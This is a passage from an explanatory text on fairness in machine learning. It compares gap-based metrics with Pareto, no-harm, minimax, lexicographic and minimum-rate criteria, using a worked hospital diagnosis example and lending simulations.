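where $\lambda$ is the weight on the gap. While group A is ahead, this equals $(1-\lambda)u_A+(1+\lambda)u_B$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, both groups' welfare counts positively, and every Pareto improvement raises the score. With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, R scores 173, S 171, Q 169, the original model 165 and P 160. The rule prefers R to S partly because of the smaller gap, but it still prefers S to leaving the model alone. Once $\lambda$ is above 1, a gain for group A lowers the score, and the hospital would choose P over its original model.

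The Pareto principle therefore rules out caring *only* about the gap, or caring about it so much that a loss to one group counts in a policy's favour, but it allows a milder concern for equality.

### Preferred treatment and preferred impact

In machine learning, the idea of judging a model by what each group would choose goes back to Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. They borrowed it from the economics of fair division, which asks how to share things out so that nobody would rather have someone else's share. Let $B_g(h)$ be the share of group $g$ that gets the good outcome, such as a loan or bail, from classifier $h$. One can also count only the people who would repay the loan or would not reoffend. If each group $g$ has its own classifier $h_g$, the system offers *preferred treatment* when

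$$B_g(h_g)\ge B_g(h_{g'})\quad\text{for all groups } g \text{ and } g'.$$

No group would then get more good outcomes by passing itself off as another group. A system offers *preferred impact* when every group gets at least as many good outcomes as it would under a classifier $h_{\text{par}}$ that achieves parity:

$$B_g(h)\ge B_g(h_{\text{par}})\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

The model for this condition is a bargaining problem in which two people divide extra resources and each keeps a fallback share if they can't agree. In the fairness setting, each group's fallback is what it would get under parity.

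Only preferred impact protects groups from levelling down. Any system that uses a single classifier for everybody automatically satisfies preferred treatment, because no group has a different classifier that another could prefer. A lender that refuses all applicants therefore satisfies it too.

Preferred impact also depends on which parity classifier the hospital uses as a baseline. If the baseline is option P, which flags 80 of every 100 sick patients in both groups, the original model already satisfies preferred impact, because it flags 90 in group A and 80 in group B. If the hospital could build a parity model that flags 85 in each group, the original model would fail the condition, since group B would do better under parity. The condition doesn't measure whether a group has lost anything compared with the previous model.

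To train a preferred-impact system, Zafar and colleagues first train a parity classifier and record how many people in each group get the good outcome. Ideally they would then find the most accurate pair of classifiers that gives each group at least that many. But numbers of people change in jumps as a classifier changes, which makes this problem very hard to solve. They use smoother substitutes. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of a person's features, $\theta^\top x$, and gives the good outcome if the sum is positive. The method minimises an ordinary training loss subject to

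$$\sum_{x\in D_g}\max(0,\theta_g^\top x)\;\ge\;\sum_{x\in D_g}\max(0,\theta_{\text{par}}^\top x)\quad\text{for every group } g,$$

where $D_g$ is the training data for the group. It thus adds up the positive scores in each group and doesn't count the people who have them. For preferred treatment, the right-hand side uses the other groups' classifiers, and the method trains all of them together.

Zafar and colleagues tested this on 20,000 simulated people in two groups. Separate classifiers with no fairness requirement were 87% accurate, but gave the good outcome to 16% of the first group and 85% of the second. A parity classifier lowered accuracy to 57%, wrongly giving good outcomes to members of the first group and wrongly denying them to members of the second. The preferred-impact system was 76% accurate and gave both groups more good outcomes than parity did. Compared with the separate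 classifiers, its only additional mistakes were good outcomes given wrongly. However, it didn't offer preferred treatment, because the second group received good outcomes 86% of the time but would have received them 96% of the time under the first group's classifier.

Zafar and colleagues also used three real datasets, on reoffending, income and police stops in New York. On all three, systems that met either condition alone lost less accuracy than the parity classifier. On the income data, a system that met both conditions was slightly less accurate than the parity classifier, perhaps because splitting the data left each of its classifiers with fewer examples. They add that parity may still be the right goal in some settings.

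### Decoupled classifiers

Systems like these train a separate model for each group. Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) studied the technique itself in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*. They start with a complaint that a group could make: a shared model is being used even though another model would be more accurate for the group and would flag just as many of its members.

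The complaint can be serious. Suppose a high value of some measurement indicates disease in a large group and health in a small one. The most accurate linear model that ignores group membership correctly classifies everyone in the large group and misclassifies everyone in the small one. Adding group membership as a feature doesn't solve the problem, because a linear model still gives the measurement the same weight for everyone.

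Dwork and colleagues define the *cost of coupling* of a family of models $\mathcal C$ as the largest loss that sharing a model can cause:

$$\max_{\mathcal D}\Big[\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\ell_{\mathcal D}(c)-\min_{c_1,\dots,c_K\in\mathcal C}\ell_{\mathcal D}(c_1,\dots,c_K)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a population, $\ell_{\mathcal D}$ is the average loss in it, and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ are separate models for $K$ groups. With two groups and a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, this cost is provably at least ¼ for linear classifiers and for decision trees of limited size. In the worst population, any shared model gives at least one group an error rate that another model of the same kind could lower by at least 25 percentage points.

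Decoupling means using a separate classifier for each group. Dwork and colleagues tested it on 47 public datasets, with an ordinary yes-or-no feature in place of sex or race, and found that it often improved performance and much less often reduced it. The researchers warn that some jurisdictions forbid decoupling in tasks such as hiring. Supporters of parity can use decoupling too, since engineers can choose the separate models to close a gap between groups.

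In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) combined decoupling with guarantees about each group's accuracy. They think parity suits hiring and sentencing, where unequal treatment may amount to wrongful discrimination. In medicine, they argue, the relevant principles are to do the best one can for patients and to do no harm. If a medical model uses sex or ethnicity, it should serve each group better than it would without that information, or at least as well.

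Let $e_g(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ on group $g$, $h_0$ a pooled model trained on everyone without group membership, and $h_g$ the model assigned to group $g$. The two guarantees are

$$\textit{Rationality:}\quad e_g(h_g)\le e_g(h_0)\quad\text{for every group } g,$$

$$\textit{Envy-freeness:}\quad e_g(h_g)\le e_g(h_{g'})\quad\text{for all groups } g \text{ and } g'.$$

Ustun and colleagues illustrate them with two groups of about 600 people. For any given set of symptoms, the answer that is right for most people with those symptoms in group A is wrong for most in group B. Any model that ignores group membership must therefore have error rates for the two groups that add up to about 100%.

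| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 33% | 67% | 34 points |
| Pooled, with equal accuracy required | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Decoupled | 33% | 33% | 0 |

The pooled model favours group A only because A has four more people in the data. Requiring equal accuracy closes the gap by making the model no better than a coin toss for either group. Decoupling also closes the gap, but without lowering accuracy for group A. Someone who checked only the gap couldn't tell the last two rows apart.

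On the training data, both guarantees hold automatically if each group gets the model with the fewest errors on its own members, because the pooled model and the other groups' models were all candidates. Ustun and colleagues point out that the guarantees are no longer automatic when engineers minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors, as Zafar and colleagues do. When Ustun and colleagues tested that method, it sometimes broke the guarantees even on the training data.

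What matters to patients, though, is how the models perform on new cases, and a model trained on a small group may have learned accidents of its data. Let $\hat\epsilon_g$ be the smallest advantage, on the training data, that group $g$'s model has over the pooled model and the other groups' models. Both guarantees hold for new cases with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every group has a positive advantage and at least

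$$n_g\ge\frac{64\ln|\mathcal H|+4\ln(2|\mathcal Z|^2/\delta)}{\hat\epsilon_g^{\,2}}$$

members in the data, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate models and $|\mathcal Z|$ the number of groups. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of people needed. With a million candidate models, two groups, an advantage of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 360,000 people in each group. Much smaller samples may be enough in practice, but few hospitals could rely on the formula alone.

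The training procedure therefore checks the guarantees on separate data. It builds a tree that splits people by attributes such as sex and age:

1. Train one pooled model for everybody.
2. Consider every way to split a current group by an attribute not yet used for it, leaving out splits that would create groups with too little data. Train a model for each new group.
3. For each possible split, compute an upper bound on the probability that some group would do better with the pooled model or another group's model. Keep the split with the lowest bound.
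4. Save the resulting set of models and repeat until no split is possible.
5. Test each saved set on people whose data played no part in the training, and discard sets that break a guarantee.
6. Among the remaining sets, choose the one with the lowest cost, such as the lowest overall error or the lowest error in the worst-served group.

The result might be one model for young men, one for older men and one for all women. Step 5 compares two models on the same people with McNemar's test, which uses the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Ustun and colleagues report that the procedure improved accuracy on real datasets without violating the guarantees on test data.

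### When personalization harms a group

Giving a model more information about patients can badly harm one group of them, as a small example in *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) shows. The example compares a generic model, which isn't given patients' age or sex, with a personalized linear model that adds a fixed amount to a patient's score for being young and another for being female.

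| Group | Sick | Healthy | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model classifies everyone as healthy, because 51 of the 101 people are, and makes 50 errors. Personalization cuts the errors to 24, but all 24 affect healthy young women, whom the model now classifies as sick.

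The cause is the model's simple form. Let an older man's score be $b$, and let the model add $y$ for youth and $f$ for being female, flagging anyone whose score is above zero. To be right about the other three groups it needs $b<0$, $b+y>0$ and $b+f>0$. A young woman's score is then

$$b+y+f=(b+y)+(b+f)-b,$$

which must be positive. The model has to be wrong about at least one group, and training sacrifices young women because they are the smallest. A separate model for each group would make no errors at all. Even without retraining anything, the hospital could use the generic model's answer for young women.

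Suriyakumar and colleagues found a much weaker version of the same pattern in a model that screened 1,152 patients for sleep apnea. Adding age and sex lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error for women under 30 fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60.

A gap metric would not have shown that two groups did worse. Average error fell, and the difference between the worst-served and best-served of the six groups shrank from 27.1 to 20.9 percentage points. The harm was small, about one more error among 49 young men and three more among 123 older women, although Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effects also appeared on test data.

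They use the term *fair use* for the requirement that personalization satisfy both rationality and envy-freeness, and they defend it partly on grounds of consent. People who tell a clinic their HIV status risk having it leak, so they can reasonably expect more accurate predictions in return. If answering gets them less accurate predictions, they have a reason to withhold the information or lie. Checking for fair use requires training only one additional model, the generic one, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of groups. Six groups need 6 comparisons with the generic model and 30 with other groups' predictions.

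### The no-harm condition

Recent work often states the central requirement without separate models or envy. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, take as the baseline a model $h_{\text{base}}$ that engineers train only to minimise average loss, with no fairness constraint. If $R$ is the loss from a prediction, an intervention that produces model $h$ meets the *no-harm condition* when

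$$\mathbb E\big[R(h(X),Y)\mid G=g\big]\le\mathbb E\big[R(h_{\text{base}}(X),Y)\mid G=g\big]\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

The conditions in this family differ mainly in the alternative that each group could point to when it complains:

| Condition | Each group must do at least as well as it would under | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred treatment | any other group's classifier | Good outcomes |
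| Preferred impact | a parity classifier | Good outcomes |
| Rationality | a pooled model that ignores group membership | Error rate |
| Envy-freeness | any other group's classifier | Error rate |
| No-harm condition | a model trained without fairness constraints | Average loss |

All of them concern groups as a whole, and a change that helps a group on average can still hurt some of its members.

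Requiring interventions to meet the no-harm condition goes further than the Pareto principle. The Pareto principle can't rank Q against the original model, but the no-harm condition rules Q out because Q hurts group A. Unanimity can't justify ruling Q out, since self-interest gives patients in group B as much reason to object to the original model as it gives patients in group A to object to Q. Supporters need a further premise, such as the medical principle that harming a patient is worse than failing to help one.

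### Avoiding harm without group labels

To check any of these conditions, someone has to know who belongs to which group. Hospitals that share patient data may have to remove such information, and people may not want to give it. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, propose a method that does without it. One model, the group classifier, sorts people into $K$ groups according to their other features. Each of these learned groups has its own prediction model $h_k$. Rationality and envy-freeness have the same form as before but apply to the learned groups. The method aims to maximise

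$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Big\{\big[\hat e_k(h_0)-\hat e_k(h_k)\big]+\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\big[\hat e_k(h_j)-\hat e_k(h_k)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat e_k$ is the error rate on training examples in learned group $k$. The first bracket is the advantage of the group's own model over the pooled model, and the second is its advantage over the other groups' models.

The objective is hard to optimise directly because changing the group classifier also changes the data on which each prediction model trains. Cai and colleagues optimise a simpler lower bound instead. They let a person belong to several groups with different probabilities, and replace the count of errors with a smooth function. The algorithm then goes through the examples, adjusting the group classifier slightly and then each prediction model, until the objective stops improving.

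Cai and colleagues prove that the learned groups can match or beat groups based on sensitive attributes. In experiments on synthetic and real data, their method outperformed baselines that did have access to those attributes. This is plausible, since sex or race may be a poor guide to which patients need a different model.

The result doesn't guarantee that women or Black patients will be no worse off. Suppose a learned group has 100 members, 20 of them women, and its new model makes 15 errors, compared with 20 for the pooled model. Errors among the women could still have risen from 4 to 6. The objective is also an average over groups, so a large gain in one learned group can hide a small loss in another. To know whether the method harmed a demographic group, an auditor still needs demographic labels for at least some people.

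### What this position permits

The no-harm position and gap metrics give opposite verdicts on option S, which helps patients in both groups but widens the gap. A hospital that judged by the gap alone would keep its original model and miss 30 of its 200 sick patients instead of 22. Two of the eight patients it could have helped would be in group B, the group whose disadvantage was the reason for measuring the gap.

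Someone can accept S and still care about gaps. Tan and colleagues' NH-Fair benchmark compares fairness methods by their effects on each group. They first look for models that are more accurate than the baseline for both groups, then select the one with the smallest accuracy gap. Applied to misses, this rule would reject P and Q, accept R and S as improvements, and choose R.

Someone who cares only about avoiding harm has no reason to choose R over S. Yet patients in group B could fairly complain if the hospital adopted S instead of R, because S misses 18 of every 100 sick patients in their group and R would miss 15. They would still be better off than under the old model, but that does not answer their complaint. Patients in group A could make a similar complaint about R, which misses five more of every 100 sick patients in their group than S does, and the hospital has to decide whose complaint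 is stronger.

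## The case for putting the worst-off group first

The hospital can't satisfy both complaints, but it could side with the group that would otherwise be worst off. Group B is worst off under either option, so on this view the hospital should choose R. Like the no-harm position, this view is based on how well each group does in absolute terms. It also provides a way to choose between improvements when several are available.

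The best-known source of this idea is the political philosopher John Rawls, whose *difference principle* allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a rule called *maximin*, which selects the model whose worst-off group has the highest average utility. Minimax fairness applies the same rule to errors instead of benefits. Rawls wrote about a society's main institutions, so applying his principle to one hospital's software extends it.

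Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Suppose a sick patient is equally likely to belong to group A or group B and doesn't know which. A cautious patient would choose R, because the worse-off group's risk of a miss is 15% under R and 18% under S. A patient who only wanted the lowest overall chance of a miss would choose S, because that chance is 11% under S and 12% under R. The argument therefore supports maximin only for people who care much more about avoiding the worst position than about their overall odds. Baumann and colleagues think such caution is reasonable in health care.

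The priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is less extreme, because a large enough gain for a better-off group can outweigh a small loss for the worst-off. Sufficientarianism sets a floor that every group must reach and allows inequalities above it.

### Three rankings of the hospital's options

The table scores the hospital's options by highest miss rate, total misses, and the sum of the squared miss rates, a simple way to score models under the priority view. Lower is better in every column.

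| Option | Misses per 100 sick, A and B | Highest | Total | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 and 20 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Q | 14 and 16 | 16 | 30 | 452 |
| R | 9 and 15 | 15 | 24 | 306 |
| S | 4 and 18 | 18 | 22 | 340 |
| Baseline | 10 and 20 | 20 | 30 | 500 |

S has the fewest misses in total, but R ranks first on the other two measures. Squaring gives priority to the worse off because each extra miss adds more to the score when a group already has many. One more miss per 100 adds 31 to the score if the group has 15, but only 19 if it has 9. Moving from S to R lowers group B's part of the score by 99 and raises group A's by 65, so R has the better (lower) score, by 34.

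Minimax fairness ranks Q above S because Q's highest miss rate is lower. The priority view ranks S well ahead because its sum of squares is lower, 340 to 452. Moving from S to Q means missing ten more of every 100 sick patients in group A to catch two more in group B. A supporter of minimax fairness has to say that no number of additional misses in group A could outweigh those two patients, as long as A remained the better-served group.

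The rule also ranks P and the baseline equally, because both have a highest rate of 20, even though P is a case of levelling down. Han and colleagues point out that minimising the highest error guarantees only *weak* Pareto optimality, which means that no other model is better for every group. Another model may be better for some groups and equally good for the rest.

### Why equal errors can't beat minimax

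*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) closes this loophole by considering only models on the Pareto frontier and choosing the one that minimizes the highest group error. Within a fixed class of models, this minimax model is at least as good for every group as any model that achieves parity by giving all groups the same error.

The proof takes one line. Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of models and $e_g(h)$ the error of model $h$ on group $g$. Let $h^*$ be a minimax model, so that

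$$\max_g e_g(h^*)\le\max_g e_g(h)\quad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal H.$$

Let $h'$ be any model in $\mathcal H$ that has the same error $e'$ on every group. Then for each group $g$,

$$e_g(h^*)\;\le\;\max_k e_k(h^*)\;\le\;\max_k e_k(h')\;=\;e'.$$

The first step holds because no group's error can exceed the highest group error. The second holds because $h^*$ minimizes the highest group error over the class, and $h'$ belongs to the class. The last holds because every group has error $e'$ under $h'$. If any group's error under $h^*$ is strictly below $e'$, the minimax model is a Pareto improvement on the equal-error model.

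The result also shows how to equalise errors. A developer can train a minimax model, whose highest group error is $M$, and then add mistakes for every group with a lower error until all errors equal $M$. By the proof, no equal-error model in the class has a common error below $M$. Starting from option R, the hospital could let its model miss six more of every 100 sick patients in group A, which gives 15 misses per 100 in both groups. This is better than P for both groups, but the six additional misses are a waste because they help nobody in group B. Martinez and colleagues leave the choice between the minimax model and its equalised version to policymakers.

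The proof applies only when both models come from the same class and are judged by the same measure of error. It doesn't show that a blind minimax model is as good for each group as an attribute-aware model with equal errors. It also doesn't show that a model that minimizes the worst-off group's *overall* error has fewer misses in every group than a model with equal miss rates, because the first model could offset extra misses with fewer false alarms.

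Minimax and equality sometimes coincide. Martinez and colleagues show that if a model with equal errors across groups lies on the Pareto frontier, its errors are the minimax errors. Scarcity can also make the two coincide. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) proves that, under a technical condition, the maximin allocation of a limited resource correctly serves the same share of each group's members. If it served a larger share of one group, the decision-maker could raise the minimum by moving some of that group's resources to the groups with the smallest share.

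### Three or more groups

Martinez and colleagues note that with two groups, the model on the Pareto frontier with the smallest gap is also the minimax model. With three groups, the two can differ. Suppose one model has errors of 10%, 25% and 30% on three groups, and another has errors of 14%, 14% and 32%. Neither dominates the other. The second model has the smaller gap between its best- and worst-served groups (18 points against 20), but it is worse for the first and third groups. Minimax fairness selects the first model because its highest error is lower.

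A third group also makes ties more important. Compare these two models for groups of equal size:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 30% | 25% | 5% | 20.0% |
| Model W | 30% | 20% | 12% | 20.7% |

Both have a highest error of 30%, so minimax fairness can't choose between them. A designer could break the tie by choosing the lower average error, which would select V. But Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, ask why someone who cares about the worst-off group should stop caring about disadvantage once that group's error has been minimised. They propose minimising the highest error first, then the second-highest among the models that remain, and so on. This *lexicographic* rule selects W.

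Formally, let $e_{(j)}(h)$ be the $j$th highest group error of model $h$, and let $\mathcal H_0$ be the whole class. At each stage,

$$\gamma_j=\min_{h\in\mathcal H_{j-1}}e_{(j)}(h),\qquad \mathcal H_j=\{h\in\mathcal H_{j-1}:e_{(j)}(h)=\gamma_j\}.$$

Minimax fairness is the first stage, and a model that remains after all the stages can't be Pareto dominated. Any model that dominated it would have a lower error at the first place where the two models' sorted errors differed, and so would have replaced it. For the hospital's options, the second stage ranks the baseline above P.

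*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) reports a related result from social choice theory. The "least-difference" principle accepts an inequality if reducing it would hurt someone or fail to help the worst-off. Under reasonable assumptions, any solution that satisfies both this principle and Pareto efficiency must be lexicographic.

In practice, though, the rule can be very sensitive to small mistakes in measurement. Diana and colleagues give an example in which engineers can use either of two models or any random mixture of them. The first model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% on three groups. The second, in one version of the example, has errors of 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule selects the first model, because any use of the second raises the highest error. But if the engineers overestimate the lowest achievable maximum as 50.1%, they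 can mix the models evenly, which gives errors of 50.1%, 25% and 25%. Overestimating by a tenth of a point has raised the lowest group error from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues respond by defining an approximate version of the rule. They prove that a model that meets this version on a large enough sample also approximately meets it in the population.

### How to train a minimax model

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) describes training as a game between a learner, who chooses models, and a regulator, who decides how much each group counts.

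1. Give each group $k$ a starting weight $\lambda_k$ equal to its share of the data.
2. Train the model $h_t$ that minimises the weighted sum of group errors, $\sum_k\lambda_k e_k(h)$.
3. Measure the error of $h_t$ on each group and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_t e_k(h_t))$, where $\eta_t$ controls the size of the change. Groups with higher errors gain weight relative to the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds.
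5. Keep all $T$ models, and pick one at random for each decision.

If the hospital began with equal weights and errors of 10% and 20%, a step size of 1 would raise group B's share of the weight from 50% to about 52.5%, so B's errors would count slightly more in training the next model. With $K$ groups, $T=\ln K/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds bring the highest group error to within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible value. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds.

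The guarantee assumes that the learner can find the best weighted model in every round. It can for ordinary linear regression, but training a classifier usually requires a smooth substitute for the number of errors, which makes the method a heuristic without a guarantee.

The finished system doesn't need anyone's group as an input, which matters where the law forbids lenders or insurers to use that information. Groups can also overlap, so the same model can protect women, Black people and Black women. The system still relies on chance, as equalized odds processing can, but it applies the same random procedure to everyone.

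Diana and colleagues used arrest records of 4,904 people from Broward County, Florida, the data behind the COMPAS dispute, to compare the method with an algorithm that equalizes errors across groups. The task was to predict who would reoffend within two years, and the groups were defined by race and by sex at the same time. Both methods used the same kind of linear classifier. The minimax model's error ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5% across groups, while the equal-error model's was 38–39% for every group. Even the group that the minimax model served worst had an error about six percentage points higher under the equal-error model.

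These figures come from the training data, so results for new defendants might differ. The proof already implied that equal errors couldn't be better for any group, and the experiment shows that they can be much worse for every group. The effect was milder on records of bicycle hire in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, where equality raised the errors for autumn and winter to the minimax level and left the other seasons unchanged.

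Minimax fairness needs an adjustment if only misses count as errors, because a model can reduce every group's miss rate to zero by flagging everybody. The hospital in the example avoids this only because false alarms are fixed. Shah and colleagues solve the problem by treating the sick and healthy members of each group as separate groups. Unless the resulting model gives everyone the same answer, at least one sick group and at least one healthy group tie for the highest error rate.

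Diana and colleagues instead set a ceiling $\gamma$ on each group's rate of false negatives or false positives and minimise the overall error subject to that ceiling. During training, the regulator raises a group's extra weight while its rate is above the ceiling and lowers the weight, to zero if necessary, while the rate is below. On the COMPAS data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in the worst-affected group. Capping every group's rate at 5% raised the overall error to 39%, and removing false positives altogether raised it to 44%.

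### When helping the worst-off group harms another

Putting the worst-off group first favors Q over the hospital's original model because Q's highest miss rate is lower, whereas the Pareto test can't rank the two and the no-harm condition rules Q out. Q also has the lower sum of squares (452 against 500). If R and S weren't available, someone who put the worst-off group first would switch to Q, accepting four more missed diagnoses in group A for four fewer in group B.

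They could tell patients in group A that A would still be better served than B, and that keeping the original model would leave patients in B with a stronger complaint. This reply works only if a 20% miss rate is a greater disadvantage than a 14% one. That is plausible if the groups are equally easy to diagnose, but less clear if the disease is harder to detect in group B, because a model could then do almost as well as possible for B and still miss a larger share of cases there.

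Han and colleagues propose a measure that allows for such differences. A group's *relative improvement* is the share of its possible gain that a model achieves:

$$\rho_g(h)=\frac{e_g(h_0)-e_g(h)}{e_g(h_0)-e_g(h_g^*)},$$

where $h_0$ is the baseline and $h_g^*$ is the best model for group $g$ alone. The rule is to make the lowest relative improvement as high as possible. It can't harm any group if the baseline is one of the available models, because the baseline itself scores zero for every group, so the best model's lowest score is at least zero.

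Income predictions for workers in North Dakota, based only on age, illustrate the difference between minimax regret and the relative rule. The possible improvement over predicting the average income is about ten times larger for non-white workers than for white workers. Minimax regret minimises the largest gap between a group's error and the lowest error that group could have. It gives non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement, but white workers get −74%, which means the model predicts their incomes less accurately than the baseline does. Under the relative rule, both groups get 57%.

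The same measure would reverse the choice between R and S. Suppose the lowest miss rates in the hospital's table, 4 for group A and 15 for group B, are the best that each group could have. R gives B all of its possible improvement but gives A only about 17%. S gives A all of its possible improvement and B 40%. The lower of the two shares is therefore higher under S. Two designers who both want to help the worst-off group can disagree about which group that is if one compares miss rates and the other compares shares of possible improvement.

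### Minimum rate constraints

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group to have at least a stated selection rate, recall or precision (the share of flags that are correct). A designer can meet such a requirement only by raising the rates that fall below the minimum, not by making a better-served group worse off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues show the difference on the Adult dataset, which researchers use to practise predicting people's incomes. An ordinary classifier gives far fewer positive answers to women than to men. They adjusted the cut-offs for women and men separately, tried many combinations, and kept those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. When they measured fairness by the demographic parity gap, the selection rate for men fell steadily as the gap closed. When they used the lower of the two selection rates instead,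 the rate for women rose until it reached the rate for men, and then both rose together.

They then compared three ways to help women:

| Method | Selection rate for women | Selection rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rises | Falls to meet it |
| Full levelling up | Rises to men's original rate | Unchanged |
| Partial levelling up | Rises as far as under demographic parity | Unchanged |

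Only demographic parity made predictions less accurate for men. Partial levelling up gave women the same selection rate as demographic parity did and was more accurate overall, although it left a gap. Full levelling up closed the gap but lowered accuracy more. If being selected is a benefit, partial levelling up is a Pareto improvement on demographic parity.

These results come from the training data. They also depend on the decision-maker being able to handle more positive answers, many of which will be wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that in cancer screening, hospitals would need additional resources to follow up the false alarms.

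A floor needs a second rule to choose among the models that reach it. Suppose the hospital allows at most 18 misses per 100 sick patients in either group, then chooses the model with the fewest total misses. It will choose S. With a limit of 16, Q and R pass, and it will choose R. With a limit of 14, no option passes. Diana and colleagues use a ceiling of the same form, and the lowest ceiling that any model can meet gives minimax fairness. Someone therefore has to decide how many misses are acceptable, and Mittelstadt and colleagues want this discussed wherever a system is used.

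### Choosing a pattern of justice

Baumann and colleagues bring these rules together in a framework that asks a designer to make four choices:

1. *Utility.* How good or bad is each outcome for the person concerned?
2. *Relevant groups.* Which groups should the designer compare?
3. *Claim differentiator.* Which people have equal claims to the benefit? It might be everyone, or only those who are sick.
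4. *Pattern of justice.* How should the groups' average utilities relate to each other?

The familiar gap metrics all use equality as the pattern. For equal opportunity, the designer assumes that a correct flag is worth the same to everyone, that only people with $Y=1$ have a claim, and that the groups' averages must match. For demographic parity, everyone has an equal claim and every positive answer is equally good. The framework allows a designer to keep the first three choices and change the fourth. If $u_g$ is the number of sick patients per 100 whom the model flags in group $g$, the patterns lead to different choices among P, Q, R and S:

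| Pattern | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | $u_A=u_B$ | P |
| Maximin | Maximise the lower of $u_A$ and $u_B$ | R |
| Priority | Maximise $k\,u_{\text{worst}}+u_{\text{better}}$, with $k>1$ | S if $k<5/3$, R if $k>5/3$ |
| Sufficiency | $u_g\ge t$ for every group | Q or R if $t=84$ |

The formula for priority is questionable because it gives extra weight to whichever group is behind, however well off that group is, while the priority view is about absolute levels. With two groups and $k=(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$, it also ranks models exactly as the previous section's score $W$ does, and $W$ is a total with a penalty for the gap. The sum of squares fits the priority view better because each group's part of the score depends only on its own misses.

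The patterns also apply only to group averages, whereas Hertweck and colleagues define their patterns for individuals. Their egalitarian test therefore checks whether all equally deserving people have the same utility.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* contains a later version of the framework and recommends it to auditors assessing a company's claim that its system is fair. The framework makes the company's moral assumptions easier to dispute, though it doesn't establish which pattern is right.

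Baumann and colleagues' main example is a new cancer drug that cures patients but gives some of them serious side effects. They measure a year's harm in disability-adjusted life years, where 1 is the loss of a full year of health. A patient treated without side effects loses nothing, an untreated patient loses 0.4, and a patient with side effects loses 0.8. If $p$ is the chance of avoiding side effects, treatment has an expected loss of $0.8(1-p)$, so it is worthwhile only when $p$ is above one half. Patients in a minority group are less likely to avoid side effects because the drug's trials included too few of them, so the hospital treats fewer of them.

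Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat more minority patients, fewer majority patients, or both. A minority patient with $p=0.4$ who was now treated would go from an expected loss of 0.4 to 0.48, and a majority patient with $p=0.7$ who no longer got the drug would go from 0.24 to 0.4, so both groups could end up worse off. Baumann and colleagues avoid this by using maximin together with the life-year figures. Maximin alone wouldn't be enough, because if the hospital still counted every treatment as a benefit, the rule would require treating everyone, including patients whom the drug would probably harm.

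## Better off in what respect, for whom, and compared with what

The Pareto test has the same weakness as maximin in the cancer drug example, because the result depends on whether the hospital counts every treatment as a benefit. Before the test can be useful, someone has to decide what counts as a benefit, whose benefit matters and what to compare the change with. Even then, it leaves many changes unranked.

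### What counts as a benefit

A loan can hurt the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assume that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after a repaid loan and falls by 150 after a default. For a borrower who has probability $p$ of repaying, the expected change is

$$75p-150(1-p)=225p-150,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at $p=4/5$. If it cares only about profit, it will turn down everyone whom a loan would be expected to hurt, along with some people whom a loan would probably help.

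Demographic parity can lead a bank to lend beyond the point where more loans help borrowers. Liu and colleagues simulated this with data on 301,536 American credit scores. To approve equal shares of Black and white applicants, the bank lent to so many Black applicants with low scores that the group's average score fell. When a default cost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously, and parity no longer lowered the average score. An evaluator who only counted loans couldn't distinguish these cases.

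Accuracy can even rise because people have become worse off. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, simulated a lender that gives some weight to lowering the highest group rejection rate. In one extreme case, a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and nothing could raise it. As that weight increased, the lender approved more Black applicants, many of whom defaulted, and the group's average chance of repaying a future loan fell. The lender's accuracy still improved in the next round because more of the people it rejected would have defaulted.

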